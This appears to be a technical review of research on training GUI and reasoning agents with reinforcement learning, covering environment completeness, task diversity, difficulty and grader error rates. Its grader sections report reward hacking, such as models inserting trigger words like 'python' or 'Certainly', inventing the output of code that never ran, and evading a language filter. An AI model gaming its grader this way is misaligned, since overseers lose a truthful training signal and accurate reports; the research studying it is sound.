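Builders often leave parts out of an environment to save money. *How Complete Must an Environment Be to Train a Capable GUI Agent?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how this affects agents that operate phone apps through their screens. The researchers used MobileGym, a phone simulator that runs in a web browser, and trained Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a small open model that can read screenshots.

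Training used 192 task templates, which are instructions with details that vary, such as the time of an alarm. In each of 16 training steps, the model attempted 12 tasks eight times each, for a total of 1,536 attempts. Wang and colleagues then tested every agent in the complete environment, regardless of where it had trained. They used 155 templates with three random seeds, for a total of 465 test episodes. Training had included 132 of these templates with different details, and the other 23 were new.

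Each experiment reduced one kind of coverage. In one, an attempt earned a reward only if it followed a single reference path to the goal. In another, the researchers kept the records a task needed but removed some or all of the unrelated ones, such as other alarms or messages. In the last, they switched off features the task did not need, such as the stopwatch during alarm tasks.

| Training environment | Successes out of 465 | Success rate |
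| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 180 | 38.71% |
| Complete | 240 | 51.61% |
| One rewarded path per task | 191 | 41.08% |
| No unrelated records | 223 | 47.96% |
| At most one unrelated record per list | 220 | 47.31% |
| At most two unrelated records per list | 231 | 49.68% |
| No unneeded features | 261 | 56.13% |
| About half of the unneeded features | 242 | 52.04% |

Rewarding only one path removed most of the benefit of training, leaving a gain of 11 successes instead of 60. The other effects are smaller and less certain. The success rate for the complete environment had a standard deviation of about one percentage point across the seeds, so the loss of 1.93 points with two unrelated records could easily be noise. After eight steps, the ranking was different. All three agents with fewer records scored between 45.59% and 48.82%, while the agent trained in the complete environment scored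 43.44%, so the researchers would have concluded that removing records helps if they had stopped there.

### Correct solutions that earn nothing

Some builders compare the agent's actions with a reference path because this gives frequent rewards and is hard to exploit. However, this comparison can penalize an agent for completing the task another way. In one group of eight attempts at deleting an alarm, seven succeeded, each in three actions. Six of these deleted the alarm from the edit screen, and only one used a long press, as the reference path did.

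If every correct solution counts, the rewards are seven ones and a zero, with a mean of 0.875. If only the reference path counts, they are one one and seven zeros, with a mean of 0.125. Wang and colleagues calculate the standard deviation with n − 1 in the denominator, which gives 0.354 in both cases. A correct solution from the edit screen therefore has an advantage of

$$\frac{1-0.875}{0.354}=+0.354\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{0-0.125}{0.354}=-0.354.$$

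| Attempts | Advantage if every correct solution counts | Advantage if only the reference path counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One success with a long press | +0.354 | +2.475 |
| Six successes from the edit screen | +0.354 | −0.354 |
| One failure | −2.475 | −0.354 |

With the reference path, the algorithm treats six correct solutions exactly like the failure and makes them less likely. It also penalises the failure much less than it should.

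Over the run, 600 attempts reached the goal, but 267 (45%) got no reward because they took a different route from the reference. Sometimes this left the model with nothing to learn from. In a task about the cost of a drive, six successful attempts clicked on a text box before typing, a step the reference didn't include. All eight attempts at the task got a reward of zero, so every advantage was zero.

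Wang and colleagues recommend rewarding any attempt that reaches the goal. This works only if the grader can detect whether an attempt has reached it, which is harder for software tasks because incorrect programs can pass the tests.

### Why removing features helped

Removing all unrelated records from training reduced successes on familiar templates from 198 to 180 out of 396, but hardly changed successes on new templates (43 against 42). Wang and colleagues think the agent learned to use short lists and then had trouble with the full lists in the test.

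Removing features, by contrast, raised the total number of successes from 240 to 261. The improvement came from tasks in other applications, where successes rose from 101 to 128 out of 213 even though the training environments for those applications were identical in both runs. Successes went from 97 to 96 out of 183 on the tasks that had lost features, and fell from 42 to 37 out of 69 on new templates.

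Wang and colleagues traced the improvement to how their training algorithm weights long attempts. The model writes one response per action, and the algorithm gives every response in an attempt the same advantage before averaging over all responses. An attempt with $T_i$ responses and advantage $A_i$ therefore has a total weight of $T_iA_i$, so an attempt with 12 actions counts four times as much as one with three actions and the same advantage. Multiplying each advantage by $C/T_i$, where $C$ is the average number of responses per attempt, removes the effect of length.

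To test this explanation, they took the model trained for 12 steps without unneeded features and trained it further in four ways, with or without those features and with either weighting. They then tested it on 153 episodes of tasks it had practised earlier but not in the last four steps. It had solved 81 of these before the extra training. In two more pairs of runs, they applied equal weighting to only some of the tasks.

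| Weighting in the last four steps | Successes with all features | Successes without unneeded features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By length | 62 | 80 |
| Equal | 80 | 70 |
| Equal only on tasks that can lose features | 79 | 80 |
| Equal only on the other tasks | 64 | 71 |

With weighting by length, training with all features made the model forget tasks it could already do, and removing the unneeded features prevented most of this loss. Removing features made the result worse with equal weighting. Applying equal weighting only to the tasks that can lose features almost closed the gap, so those tasks caused the damage.

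Wang and colleagues argue that when all features are present, some attempts succeed only after passing through screens the task doesn't need, and weighting by length strongly reinforces these detours. In their account, the habit spreads to other tasks because one model operates all the applications. Of the 24 initial successes that the model lost with all features present, 21 turned into loops. Without the extra features, long attempts are mostly failures, so the algorithm discourages them.

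If reinforced detours caused the loss, giving equal weight to just the successful attempts should have prevented much of it, but this raised the total only from 62 to 64. The evidence that length weighting matters is therefore stronger than the evidence for how it does harm.

The recommended version of the environment, MobileGym-Lite, keeps all records and accepts every correct solution, but removes some unneeded features. An agent trained in it succeeded in 55.48% of the test episodes. Without stricter limits on the size of updates in the second half of training, the figure was 53.76%. Leaving features out also saves money. A coding agent used about 33% fewer tokens to rebuild ten applications when it implemented only the functions that the main tasks needed.

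These results all come from one small model and one simulator. A stronger model might take fewer detours, and another training algorithm might not give long attempts extra weight. Builders should therefore test a reduced environment with the model and algorithm they plan to use.

### Measuring the variety of tasks

Builders often advertise the number of tasks in a collection, but an agent may practise on only a small share of them. *AgentMercury* (2026), which generates simulated business scenarios, has 43,300 tasks. In one 200-step training run, the model learned from 3,200 of them, or 7.4%. Those tasks still included much of the collection's structural variety, so a task count alone doesn't show how varied the training was.

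Li and colleagues describe two common ways of measuring variety. Some builders convert each task description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and discard tasks whose embeddings are too similar. Others count categories, such as the kinds of tools, combinations of tools or types of website that the tasks involve. Li and colleagues say in their survey that evaluating diversity and difficulty is under-researched compared with evaluating correctness.

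The Vendi Score combines all the pairwise similarities into an effective number of different items. If the n × n matrix K contains the similarities between n environments, and λ₁ to λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, the score is

$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big)$$

A hundred identical environments have a score of 1, and a hundred completely different ones have a score of 100. Two environments with a similarity of 0.5 have eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25, so their score is about 1.75. In *SPADE* (2026), where one model designs environments while another trains in them, a fixed pool made in advance had a score of 0.12 per environment, so a hundred environments from that pool were about as varied as 12 completely different ones.

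These scores depend on what the similarity measure can detect. Tasks may need the same skill despite different wording, or have different rules despite similar descriptions. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* argues that most existing measures describe surface variety and may miss the variety of abilities that a model learns.

*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead classes two environments as structurally different if they differ in their tools, the form of their state, the rules by which that state changes or their grader's interface. Changing the content, for example by choosing a new bug in the same software project, does not create a new structure. The paper also counts worlds separately, where a world is a distinct project, website or application.

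### Whether variety predicts transfer

To find out which kind of variety helps, He and colleagues trained models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on different amounts of each kind. They measured the negative logarithm of the success rate on held-out tests and fitted the curve

$$-\log p_{\text{success}}=K D^{-\alpha}+L_\infty,$$

where D is the quantity that grows and $L_\infty$ is the part of the loss that more of it can't remove. Doubling D multiplies the removable part by $2^{-\alpha}$, so a larger α means a greater benefit.

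| What grows | α | Reduction in removable loss from doubling it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different worlds | 0.44 | 26% |
| Different structures | 0.28 | 18% |
| Different tasks | 0.24–0.27 | 15–17% |
| Attempts per task | 0.11 | 7% |
| Content only | 0.07 | 5% |

In a more direct test of whether new worlds help, He and colleagues trained a software agent on 64 environments, either 64 variants of one project or eight variants each of eight projects. With the same amount of computing, the agent's success rate on unseen projects was 18.0% after training on one project and 26.1% after training on eight. They also found that adding tasks brought almost no benefit when there were few different environments. Training on thousands of tasks from a handful of projects may therefore transfer less well than the number of tasks suggests.

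He et al. estimate that new environments stop giving the greatest benefit per dollar when each one costs more than about $40. They think a software project with a working grader probably costs more than that.

The evidence that the Vendi Score predicts transfer is weaker. One *SPADE* run reached its best test result when the variety of its environments peaked, and stopped improving after the variety collapsed. These changes coincided in a single run, so something else may have caused both. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) applied the score to reasoning examples used to train models before reinforcement learning. The best models tended to have been trained on more varied examples, but a higher score did not always mean a better result.

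Some properties of a single environment may also affect transfer. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained agents in one of four text environments (an online shop, a household, a science laboratory and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban) and tested them in the others. Agents trained in the laboratory or Sokoban kept more of their abilities in the other environments than agents trained in the shop or the household, so realism did not predict transfer well. Liu and colleagues found that the better environments combined long descriptions of the current state with tasks that took many steps.

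With four environments, this pattern could easily be due to chance, and Liu and colleagues call it "indicative rather than conclusive". Attempts averaged 42.0 steps in the household, which they classed as medium, and 43.5 in the laboratory, which they classed as high. Their follow-up experiment is more convincing because it changed only one property. During training, they added irrelevant text, such as a remark that a wall was blue, to about half of the attempts. The following results are for the model that was first trained on examples from the shop, household and laboratory.

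| Training environment | Average success in the other three before training | After training | After training with irrelevant text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shop | 18.0% | 13.3% | 17.7% |
| Household | 23.5% | 16.8% | 17.9% |
| Sokoban | 26.1% | 22.3% | 23.6% |

The added text reduced the damage from training in a single environment, but no agent became better at the other environments than it was before training. This agrees with the MobileGym result on records, where practice among unrelated data also helped. It agrees less well with the benefit of removing features. The survey *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (2025) cites an argument that simple tasks in complex environments may teach more than complex tasks in simple ones. Phone agents trained without unneeded features had five fewer successes on new templates, but that difference is too small to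 settle the question.

More variety can also hurt an agent that has to keep learning. Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, built Banyan, a grid world in which an agent combines objects to make a target object. They can vary the map, the objects and the structure of the recipe separately. They measured the transfer gap, the agent's initial success on a new set of tasks minus its final success on the previous set. When the tasks changed once, more variety of any kind brought the gap closer to zero.

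Seth and colleagues then trained agents on ten sets of tasks in succession. With 16 maps and 16 recipe structures in each set, final success rose from about 69% on the first set to 94% on the tenth. With 256 of each, the transfer gap was close to zero every time the task set changed, but final success on the tenth set was only 81%. However, these agents' success on the first set rose from 77% to 93% without further practice on it. The most varied training would look best if judged by the transfer gap alone, but a developer who cares about the latest tasks would do better with less variety. The researchers found the same pattern with larger networks and in a physics-based environment, but they did not test models anywhere near the size of current language models.

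### The range of difficulty

Li and colleagues report that builders often estimate difficulty from the number of steps, tools or lines of code. These counts are easy to obtain but may not reflect difficulty, since an agent may find a long task routine and a short one impossible. A pass rate measures difficulty for a particular agent, and builders need to know how it varies across tasks as well as its average.

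Suppose an agent passes every task in one collection half the time. In another collection, it always passes half the tasks and never passes the rest. The average pass rate is 50% in both, but the second collection teaches the agent nothing under pass/fail rewards, because all attempts at a given task have the same result. *CoScale-RL* (2026) gives a formula for the average number of useful attempts in a group of N at a task with pass rate p:

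$$\hat N(p)=N\big[1-p^N-(1-p)^N\big]$$

For groups of eight, it gives 7.9 useful attempts at a pass rate of 50%, 4.6 at 10% and 2.7 at 5%.

Pass rates predict where a model improves during training. In *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), the model's success rate on problems it had solved one to six times out of eight was 0.16 to 0.18 higher the next time it attempted them. At the extremes, the rate rose by only 0.05 and 0.02.

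A task with a pass rate of zero may still be solvable. An agent that solves a task 4.6% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 64 times in a row. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) measured initial pass rates on 128 tasks with 64 attempts each and found 40 tasks with no success. The agent solved 27 of those 40 at least once in four attempts after training with group relative policy optimisation, and 36 after training with the paper's own method. A builder who had discarded all 40 as impossible would have lost many useful tasks.

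Evaluators can tell whether training extends the range of tasks an agent can solve by comparing pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, with pass^k, the chance that all k do. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time has a pass@8 of 83% but a pass^8 of less than 0.001%. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), reinforcement learning mainly made a model more reliable on tasks it could already solve and added little coverage of harder ones. Results were better on the 40 initially unsolved tasks, so the effect evidently varies between models, tasks and training methods.

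Partial credit can make difficult tasks useful for training before the agent solves any of them. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) rewarded coding agents for the fraction of new requirements they met, but gave zero if the change broke existing behaviour. Before training, their model's failed attempts on one benchmark typically passed 86% of the tests for the new behaviour, so pass/fail rewards would have ignored a lot of progress.

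After training on 1,700 tasks, the model improved on six outside benchmarks by 4.7 to 20.0 percentage points. This is good evidence that gains from training on a fairly small collection can transfer to other tasks. There was only one training run, with no comparison collection or pass/fail version, so the results don't show how much the range of difficulty or the partial credit contributed. Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, and the training tasks came from the company's own collections.

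## How grader errors shape what is learned

The one-path grader in MobileGym rejected many successful attempts. Other graders reward failed ones. The harm depends more on whether the policy can learn to trigger the error than on how often the grader errs.

### Measuring the two error rates

To measure a grader, an evaluator needs a sample of attempts with trusted labels, which may come from people, an exact calculation or a much larger test suite. She runs the grader on the same attempts and counts its mistakes separately for wrong and correct ones. This gives the false positive rate ρ⁺ and the false negative rate ρ⁻:

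$$\rho^+=\frac{\text{wrong attempts accepted}}{\text{all wrong attempts}},\qquad \rho^-=\frac{\text{correct attempts rejected}}{\text{all correct attempts}}$$

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 attempts at a hard task, of which 100 are correct. The grader accepts 70 of the correct attempts and 180 of the wrong ones, so its false positive rate ρ⁺ is 180/900 = 0.2 and its false negative rate ρ⁻ is 30/100 = 0.3. The grader is right about 79% of the attempts, but one that rejected everything would be right about 90%. Of the 250 attempts it rewards, 72% are wrong. These percentages would all change if more of the attempts were correct, even with the same error rates, so the evaluator needs to report the two rates themselves.

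El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, built a balanced sample to measure a judge's error rates. They set aside a fifth of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and changed numbers in half of the correct answers, which gave them about 747 correct and 747 wrong answers. Because the wrong answers are artificial, a judge may detect them more easily than the policy's own mistakes, in which case the measured false positive rate is too low.

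A grader can easily get a low false positive rate by objecting to every answer. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether language models notice when an answer relies on a clause no longer in force. One model caught 76% of the faults if any objection counted, but only 24% if it had to give the right reason. The judges also objected to many correct answers.

### Typical rates

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of grader errors. Answer-matching rules, which compare a final answer with a reference, mostly err by rejecting correct answers. The survey cites *From Accuracy to Robustness*, by Huang and colleagues, in which such rules rejected on average 7–14% of correct mathematics answers and 42–65% of correct general science answers. Error rates also depend heavily on a checker's settings. In an audit by Xin, four configurations of common checkers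 accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference.

Test suites tend to accept wrong programs. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, by Liu, Xia and colleagues, expanded the tests of the HumanEval benchmark 80-fold, and measured success fell by up to 19.3–28.9%. In Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the original tests of another benchmark, MBPP, accepted 15.3% of the samples that extended tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of these samples were wrong, so larger test suites also mislabel some programs. Tests written by language models can also reject correct programs. Rajan's audit of coding environments found that 61.9% of model-written repair tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

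Language-model judges lean towards accepting answers. Cai and colleagues provide the clearest comparison, running a rule-based grader and a judge on the same benchmark, MATH-500. The table also includes three reward models that El Mansouri and colleagues measured, and a weak judge that Mahmoud and colleagues compared with a panel of stronger models.

| Grader | Material | False positives | False negatives | Measured by |
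| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer-matching rule | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | Cai and colleagues |
| Language-model judge | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | Cai and colleagues |
| AceMath-7B-RM | GSM8K | 2.0% | 39.2% | El Mansouri and colleagues |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | GSM8K | 21.6% | 32.4% | El Mansouri and colleagues |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Programming problems | 53% | 23.3% | El Mansouri and colleagues |
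| Weak judge with a marking scheme | Medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% | Mahmoud and colleagues |
| Weak judge with a marking scheme | Science | 19.8% | 4.4% | Mahmoud and colleagues |

AceMath-7B-RM is a model-based grader, but its errors run in the same direction as those of rule-based graders. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a grader's errors depends on what it checks and who built it, and that its general type is a poor guide to that direction.

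### Why random errors shrink the signal

Suppose the mistakes are random. Whatever an attempt looks like, the grader accepts it with probability ρ⁺ if it is wrong and rejects it with probability ρ⁻ if it is correct. A correct attempt then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference between them is Youden's index:

$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

If r* is the intended reward (1 for a correct attempt, 0 for a wrong one), the average computed reward is ρ⁺ + Jr*. Group relative policy optimisation subtracts the group's mean. If a fraction q of attempts are correct, that mean is ρ⁺ + Jq on average, and

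$$(\rho^++Jr^*)-(\rho^++Jq)=J(r^*-q).$$

The constant ρ⁺ cancels, which leaves the signal from a perfect grader multiplied by J. The algorithm then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that this changes the factor to

$$J\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{\tilde q(1-\tilde q)}},\qquad \tilde q=\rho^++Jq,$$

where q̃ is the pass rate that the grader reports. For the grader with rates of 0.2 and 0.3, J is 0.5.

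| | Task solved 50% of the time | Task solved 10% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass rate reported by the grader | 45% | 25% |
| Signal left after subtracting the mean | 50% | 50% |
| Signal left after also dividing by the standard deviation | 50% | 35% |

On the harder task, 72% of the rewarded attempts are wrong, as in the earlier sample. The average update still favours correct attempts because the grader accepts 70% of them but only 20% of the wrong ones.

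Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens over a whole training run. In the simplest version of their model, the fraction p of wrong attempts changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where η is the step size and σ(p) the standard deviation of the rewards. Every other factor is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is above zero, wrong attempts die out. If it is zero, training has no systematic effect, and if it is below zero, wrong attempts take over. At J = 0.5, the model should need roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect grader but reach the same final accuracy.

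In one experiment, researchers randomly flipped the grader's verdicts while training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python. The model solved 12.8% of the test problems before training.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
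| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning matched the sign of J in every case. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually have caught up.

At J = 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives, perhaps partly because few attempts are correct early in training. If one attempt in a group of eight is correct, a false positive rate of 70% rewards about five wrong attempts, while a false negative rate of 70% rewards no wrong attempts. False positives might not remain the more damaging error later in training, because the same theory predicts that false negatives slow the final approach to perfect accuracy more.

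### Where the prediction fails

The prediction of equal final accuracy assumes that nothing keeps the policy close to the original model. Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from that model, and random errors weaken the reward but not the penalty. Rad and colleagues and El Mansouri and colleagues both show that training then settles at a lower accuracy, however long it continues.

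El Mansouri and colleagues tested error rates of exactly 0.2 and 0.3 on GSM8K, with such a penalty. Final accuracy fell from 74.3% to 65.9% for a small Qwen model and from 65.7% to 53.0% for a small Llama model. Using the known error rates to correct the rewards raised accuracy to 70.6% and 68.5%. Part of the loss may come from the lack of the usual limit on the size of each update. Gupta and Joshi note that restoring this limit in a short test raised accuracy without corrected rewards by about six points.

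More compute may not close the gap either. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* injected grader errors while training two small Qwen models on GSM8K, and more attempts per problem did not remove the difference in accuracy.

Models also differ in ways that J can't predict. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of the rewards, although J was still 0.4. In *Spurious Rewards*, by Shao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 points on MATH-500 with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. The Qwen model may have already seen the benchmark. It could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 when given the first 60% of each problem, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but a developer who tested a useless grader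 on this model and benchmark could easily have concluded that the grader worked.

### Random and systematic errors

The prediction fails most seriously when the errors aren't random. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call errors random if the probability of rejecting a correct attempt, or of accepting a wrong one, is the same for every task and attempt. Systematic errors depend on some property of the task or attempt, such as a particular word or format. A policy can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, but not random ones.

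Most graders' errors are probably systematic. A test suite that accepts a wrong program will normally accept it every time. Judges are fairly consistent too. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a judge graded each of ten trajectories ten times, and its verdicts on the marking scheme agreed 98.3% of the time. Little of that judge's error was therefore random, but this doesn't show that its verdicts were correct.

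Asking a judge several times therefore helps less when it repeats the same errors. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) considers the ideal case, in which a judge is wrong a quarter of the time and its errors are independent. The majority of three verdicts is then wrong 5/32 of the time, or about 16%. If the same attempt fools the judge every time, the majority is wrong as often as a single verdict. Different judges can also share errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Kohli in which the votes of nine leading models were worth only about two independent votes.

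### Ideal, delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues trained models on sums of decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can calculate the correct answer, so they could inject a chosen error into the reward and still measure true accuracy. They sorted the results into four outcomes:

- In ideal training, the grader makes almost no errors and accuracy rises normally.
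- In a delay, accuracy rises more slowly but ends up at a similar level.
- In a plateau, it rises and then stops well short of that level.
- In a collapse, it falls, often to almost nothing.

The table gives final accuracy on new problems for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, which had solved 20.6% and 16.2% before training.

| Injected error | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
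| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay, with a lower end for OLMo |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

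Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid them. In an extreme test, the grader rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected almost everything. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then learned arithmetic. If the grader rejects every answer in some subject, however, a policy cannot avoid the false negatives and would learn nothing there.

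Systematic false positives stopped or reversed learning. When the grader accepted approximate answers, the false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every attempt in a group then received the same reward, so the advantages were zero and accuracy stopped rising. Egashira and colleagues then made the grader stricter by accepting errors on only one side of the correct answer. This grader accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models ended up worse, apparently because the reward pushed them to guess consistently too high or too low. An evaluator who compared the initial error rates would have chosen the worse grader.

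The two trigger words had different effects because each came with different behaviour. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and then mostly worked through the sum correctly, while models rewarded for "python" wrote code that was never run and made up its output.

### Which triggers are dangerous

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage. If $S_t$ is the set of attempts that contain the trigger t, and A* is the advantage that a perfect grader would give, then

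$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i\in S_t}A^*_i.$$

Suppose two of four attempts are correct, so the true advantages of the four are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A phrase that appears in one correct attempt and both wrong ones has a conditional advantage of (1 − 1 − 1)/3, or about −0.33, so rewarding it would reinforce more wrong answers than correct ones.

The other factor is how often the trigger appears before training, since a policy can't profit from a phrase it never produces. Egashira and colleagues tested 51 three-word phrases, with a separate training run for each. These four runs illustrate the pattern:

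| Phrase the grader always accepts | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases associated with correct work led to plateaus whether they were common or rare. Those associated with wrong answers caused collapse if common and tended to disappear if rare. In the run with the phrase "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering.

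All 51 phrases initially appeared in 5–15% of attempts, which is a narrow range of frequencies. Single words followed the pattern less consistently. The two factors help explain what happened, but an evaluator could not use them to certify a grader as safe, because she would already have to know the trigger and which attempts were actually correct.

The effect of an error also depends on how consistently the grader makes it. When the grader accepted "python" only half the time, the models stopped exploiting it and accuracy was close to that of ideal training. The other main results held with three random seeds and on a 32-billion-parameter model, but all of them involve one kind of arithmetic and errors that the researchers designed. Errors that arise naturally can be just as harmful. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which the judge accepted stock opening phrases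 and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:".

### Why studies disagree about noise

Gupta and Joshi argue that the kind of grader error explains most of the conflict between papers such as Plesner and colleagues' *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* and Zhu and Kang's *Noisy Data Is Destructive*. The studies that found little harm flipped verdicts at random. Lv and colleagues, for example, flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. Zhu and Kang instead replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers, which training then reinforced.

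*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) explains that the effect of a wrong answer in the key depends on whether the policy ever gives that answer. If it never does, every attempt fails and the task teaches nothing. If it sometimes does, the grader rewards the mistake. The paper also reports that performance on correctly and wrongly labelled problems improves similarly at first and diverges later, so a short training run can make wrong labels look harmless.

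The explanation is incomplete, because *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also used the model's most frequent wrong answers as labels and found that they did much less harm. Accuracy stayed close to normal in most settings when up to 30% of the labels were wrong. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science at up to 70%, while a Llama model learned the wrong labels almost as quickly as the right ones. Some of the disagreement is also about wording. Zhu and Kang's average loss was only 1.5 points with 10% of the labels wrong and 9.8 points with all of them wrong.

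A systematic false positive can be harmless too. In Zhang's study, gaps in the MBPP tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2. Wrong programs that passed did not become more common over 800 steps, presumably because the model found no general method for producing them.

The evidence that errors are harmless is strongest for random errors, Qwen models and mathematics. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Most of the tasks were mathematical, and no study tested how grader errors affect agents trained on long tasks. Developers who use a language-model judge to train an office agent therefore have little direct evidence about the effects of its errors.

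### Error rates that drift

A grader's error rate, like a reward model's average error, depends on which attempts it grades, and training changes those attempts. Suppose a judge's only errors are accepting wrong answers that contain a certain phrase, and 1% of wrong answers contain it. The false positive rate is 1% and J is 0.99. If the policy learns to use the phrase every time, the false positive rate rises to 100% and J falls to 0, even though the judge hasn't changed.

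A grader's error rates can also change without any such exploit, because a more capable model makes mistakes that are harder to notice. Gupta and Joshi cite *Variation in Verification*, by Zhou and colleagues, in which a judge that had no reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. It also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. These measurements compared different models. Mahmoud and colleagues followed a model through training with a weak medical judge. Among the criteria that the judge newly marked as met, the share of wrong verdicts grew from 39% to 65%.

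Occasionally using a perfect grader helps only in the milder cases. When Egashira and colleagues used one every tenth step, learning was delayed instead of reaching a plateau. To prevent the "python" collapse, they had to use it every second step. Even then, most models kept producing the trigger alongside correct reasoning, so they could still exploit the faulty grader.

### A judge that can inspect the environment

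Some errors occur because the judge can't see the evidence. For example, an agent's last screenshots may show only one slide of a presentation when the task was to add notes to every slide. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lets a judge query the live environment after the agent has finished. The judge writes a short list of checks and marks each one as satisfied, violated or unresolved. If any check is unresolved and none is violated, a second model operates the computer to look for evidence, with instructions not to change anything. The judge can request this twice.

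The test used 414 recorded attempts at OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. The labels came from the benchmark's own grading programs, not from people. A trained judge with 4 billion parameters agreed with these labels 74.1% of the time from the recorded evidence alone and 82.0% of the time with up to two rounds of inspection. Most of the gain came from the first round.

The judge also needed training to learn which checks to request and when to stop. Without training, the same model with the same access to the environment agreed only 73.7% of the time. The training reward for a correct verdict was 1 without inspection and 0.7 with it, and the penalty for a wrong verdict was 0.7 without inspection and 0.3 with it. If inspection would make the judge 90% sure, inspecting gives a higher expected reward whenever the judge is less than about 76% sure beforehand.

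With prompting alone, GPT-5.4 reached 81.9% on OSWorld, so the small judge's advantage there was negligible. But across desktop, phone and web tasks, the small judge averaged 74.1%, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.4 with examples in its prompt.

The researchers then used the trained judge as the grader while training another agent. It agreed with the benchmark's programs 81.4% of the time and had a false negative rate of 4.6%, compared with 77.8% and 10.0% for the untrained judge. The trained judge tried to inspect the environment after only 4.3% of attempts, so most of this improvement must have come from better use of the recorded evidence. The researchers don't report the false positive rate during training, so J is unknown.

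The VeriCUA agent improved slightly. Before training, it solved 123 of 280 tasks at least once in four attempts. It solved 128 after training with the untrained judge and 132 after training with the trained one. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse. The VeriCUA agent improved with a judge of about that accuracy, so no single accuracy threshold separates useful judges from harmful ones.

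### What a grader report should contain

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol based on the problems they found:

| Subject | What to report |
| --- | --- |
| The grader | Its identity, version and settings, what it covers, how it extracts answers, and which separate grader produced the final evaluation |
| Its errors | Both error rates, or J with a margin of error, on the policy's own attempts at the start and end of training; whether the errors are random or systematic; the results of deliberate attacks on model judges; how often the grader gives no valid verdict |
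| Training | The true reward beside the training reward; the final version of the model as well as the best one; success in one attempt and in several; variation between runs |
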